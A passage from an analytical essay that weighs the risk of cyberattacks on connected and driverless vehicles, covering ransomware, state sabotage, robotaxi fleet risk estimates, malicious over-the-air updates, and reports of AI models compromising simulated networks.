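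Mass stoppages, by contrast, can make money for attackers. An attacker who could keep a delivery company's vans from starting could demand a ransom to release them. A 2026 report by Upstream, another seller of vehicle security, describes ransomware as one of the fastest-growing kinds of attack on the industry, according to Used Car News' *AI Opens Automotive Tech to Cyber Attacks*. Both firms profit from alarm, but ransomware works against hospitals and factories, so criminals will probably use it against vehicle fleets too. An operator can pay the ransom or restore its systems, so such an attack would probably be expensive but kill few people.

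States have more patience and skill than most criminals, and some could order a manufacturer to help. Slashdot's *Are There Cybersecurity Risks in Over-the-Air Tech Used in Autos?* quotes Gabriel Lim, a Singaporean analyst, who told CNBC that Norway, Denmark and Britain had expressed concern that a foreign actor might sabotage the controls of a moving vehicle. Ruter's test in Norway supports only the narrower worry that the maker could in theory stop a bus, but CBT News' *Cybersecurity concerns grow as OTA vehicle technology spreads* reports that the test prompted investigations in Britain and Denmark.

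A government that killed thousands of people through their cars would risk a war, so outside wartime it would have strong reasons not to. Stopping vehicles during a crisis would be easier to deny and reverse, and could delay troops or ambulances. A state with access to vehicles is therefore more likely to stop them than to use them to kill thousands, and a stoppage could be far deadlier in wartime than on an ordinary day. The risk of war is a weaker deterrent if the victim can't identify the attacker. Consumer Watchdog notes that online attacks can be nearly impossible to trace and that a clever hacker could make somebody else look responsible.

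The group's claim that such an attack would be cheap is less persuasive. It is based on carmakers' reward programmes, which pay at most a few tens of thousands of dollars for a security flaw. But one flaw is rarely enough to control a car, as the Jeep attack showed. The price of a single flaw doesn't cover the cost of finding a complete route to the brakes, making it work on a million cars and keeping it secret.

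### How the balance could shift

Several of the sceptics' arguments apply less to driverless fleets. A robotaxi company's cars all run the same driving policy, so variety among models protects them much less, and no driver can take over. With the robotaxi inputs above, each vehicle in the fleet adds 0.003 expected deaths. The 20,000 cars that Waymo reportedly plans would therefore give 60 expected deaths, and it would take about 333,000 cars to reach 1,000. Present robotaxi fleets are too small to kill thousands in random crashes. Unsupervised self-driving private cars would be more dangerous in this respect, because one maker could have millions of them on the same software, with nobody ready to brake.

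Quick repairs also would not protect against malware that is already in the cars and acts in all of them at once. The maker would have to find it beforehand. The calculation above suggests that a large infection is hard to hide, but a malicious update sent through the maker's own channel could reach the whole fleet in one night and act the next morning, before anyone had time to look for it. Releasing updates in stages would help only if the update channel also prevented an intruder from bypassing the stages.

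AI may make it cheaper to break into a carmaker's network. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that these two OpenAI models had compromised a simulated company network unaided in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer one. The network had no active defenders, and the test did not involve vehicles. Researchers have repeatedly shown that attackers can reach cars through a carmaker's backend, which is also a company network. Reaching the brakes from there is a separate problem that requires knowledge of each car model's electronics, and the institute's result is no evidence that AI can solve it. But if AI shortened the three years of work behind the Jeep attack to a few weeks, attackers could prepare separate attacks for many car models, and the variety of private cars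 would protect them less than it does now.

Defenders can use the same tools. *AI scares and excites cybersecurity professionals at WCX* (Baldwin, 2026) reports that vehicle-security specialists at a 2026 engineering conference expected AI and software-based cars to make their work both easier and harder. A robotaxi company that uses AI to find a flaw can repair its whole fleet within days. Owners of private cars may be worse off, because cars often stay on the road for 20 years and a maker may stop sending security updates long before then. Attackers could use the newest AI models to search those old cars for flaws that nobody would fix.
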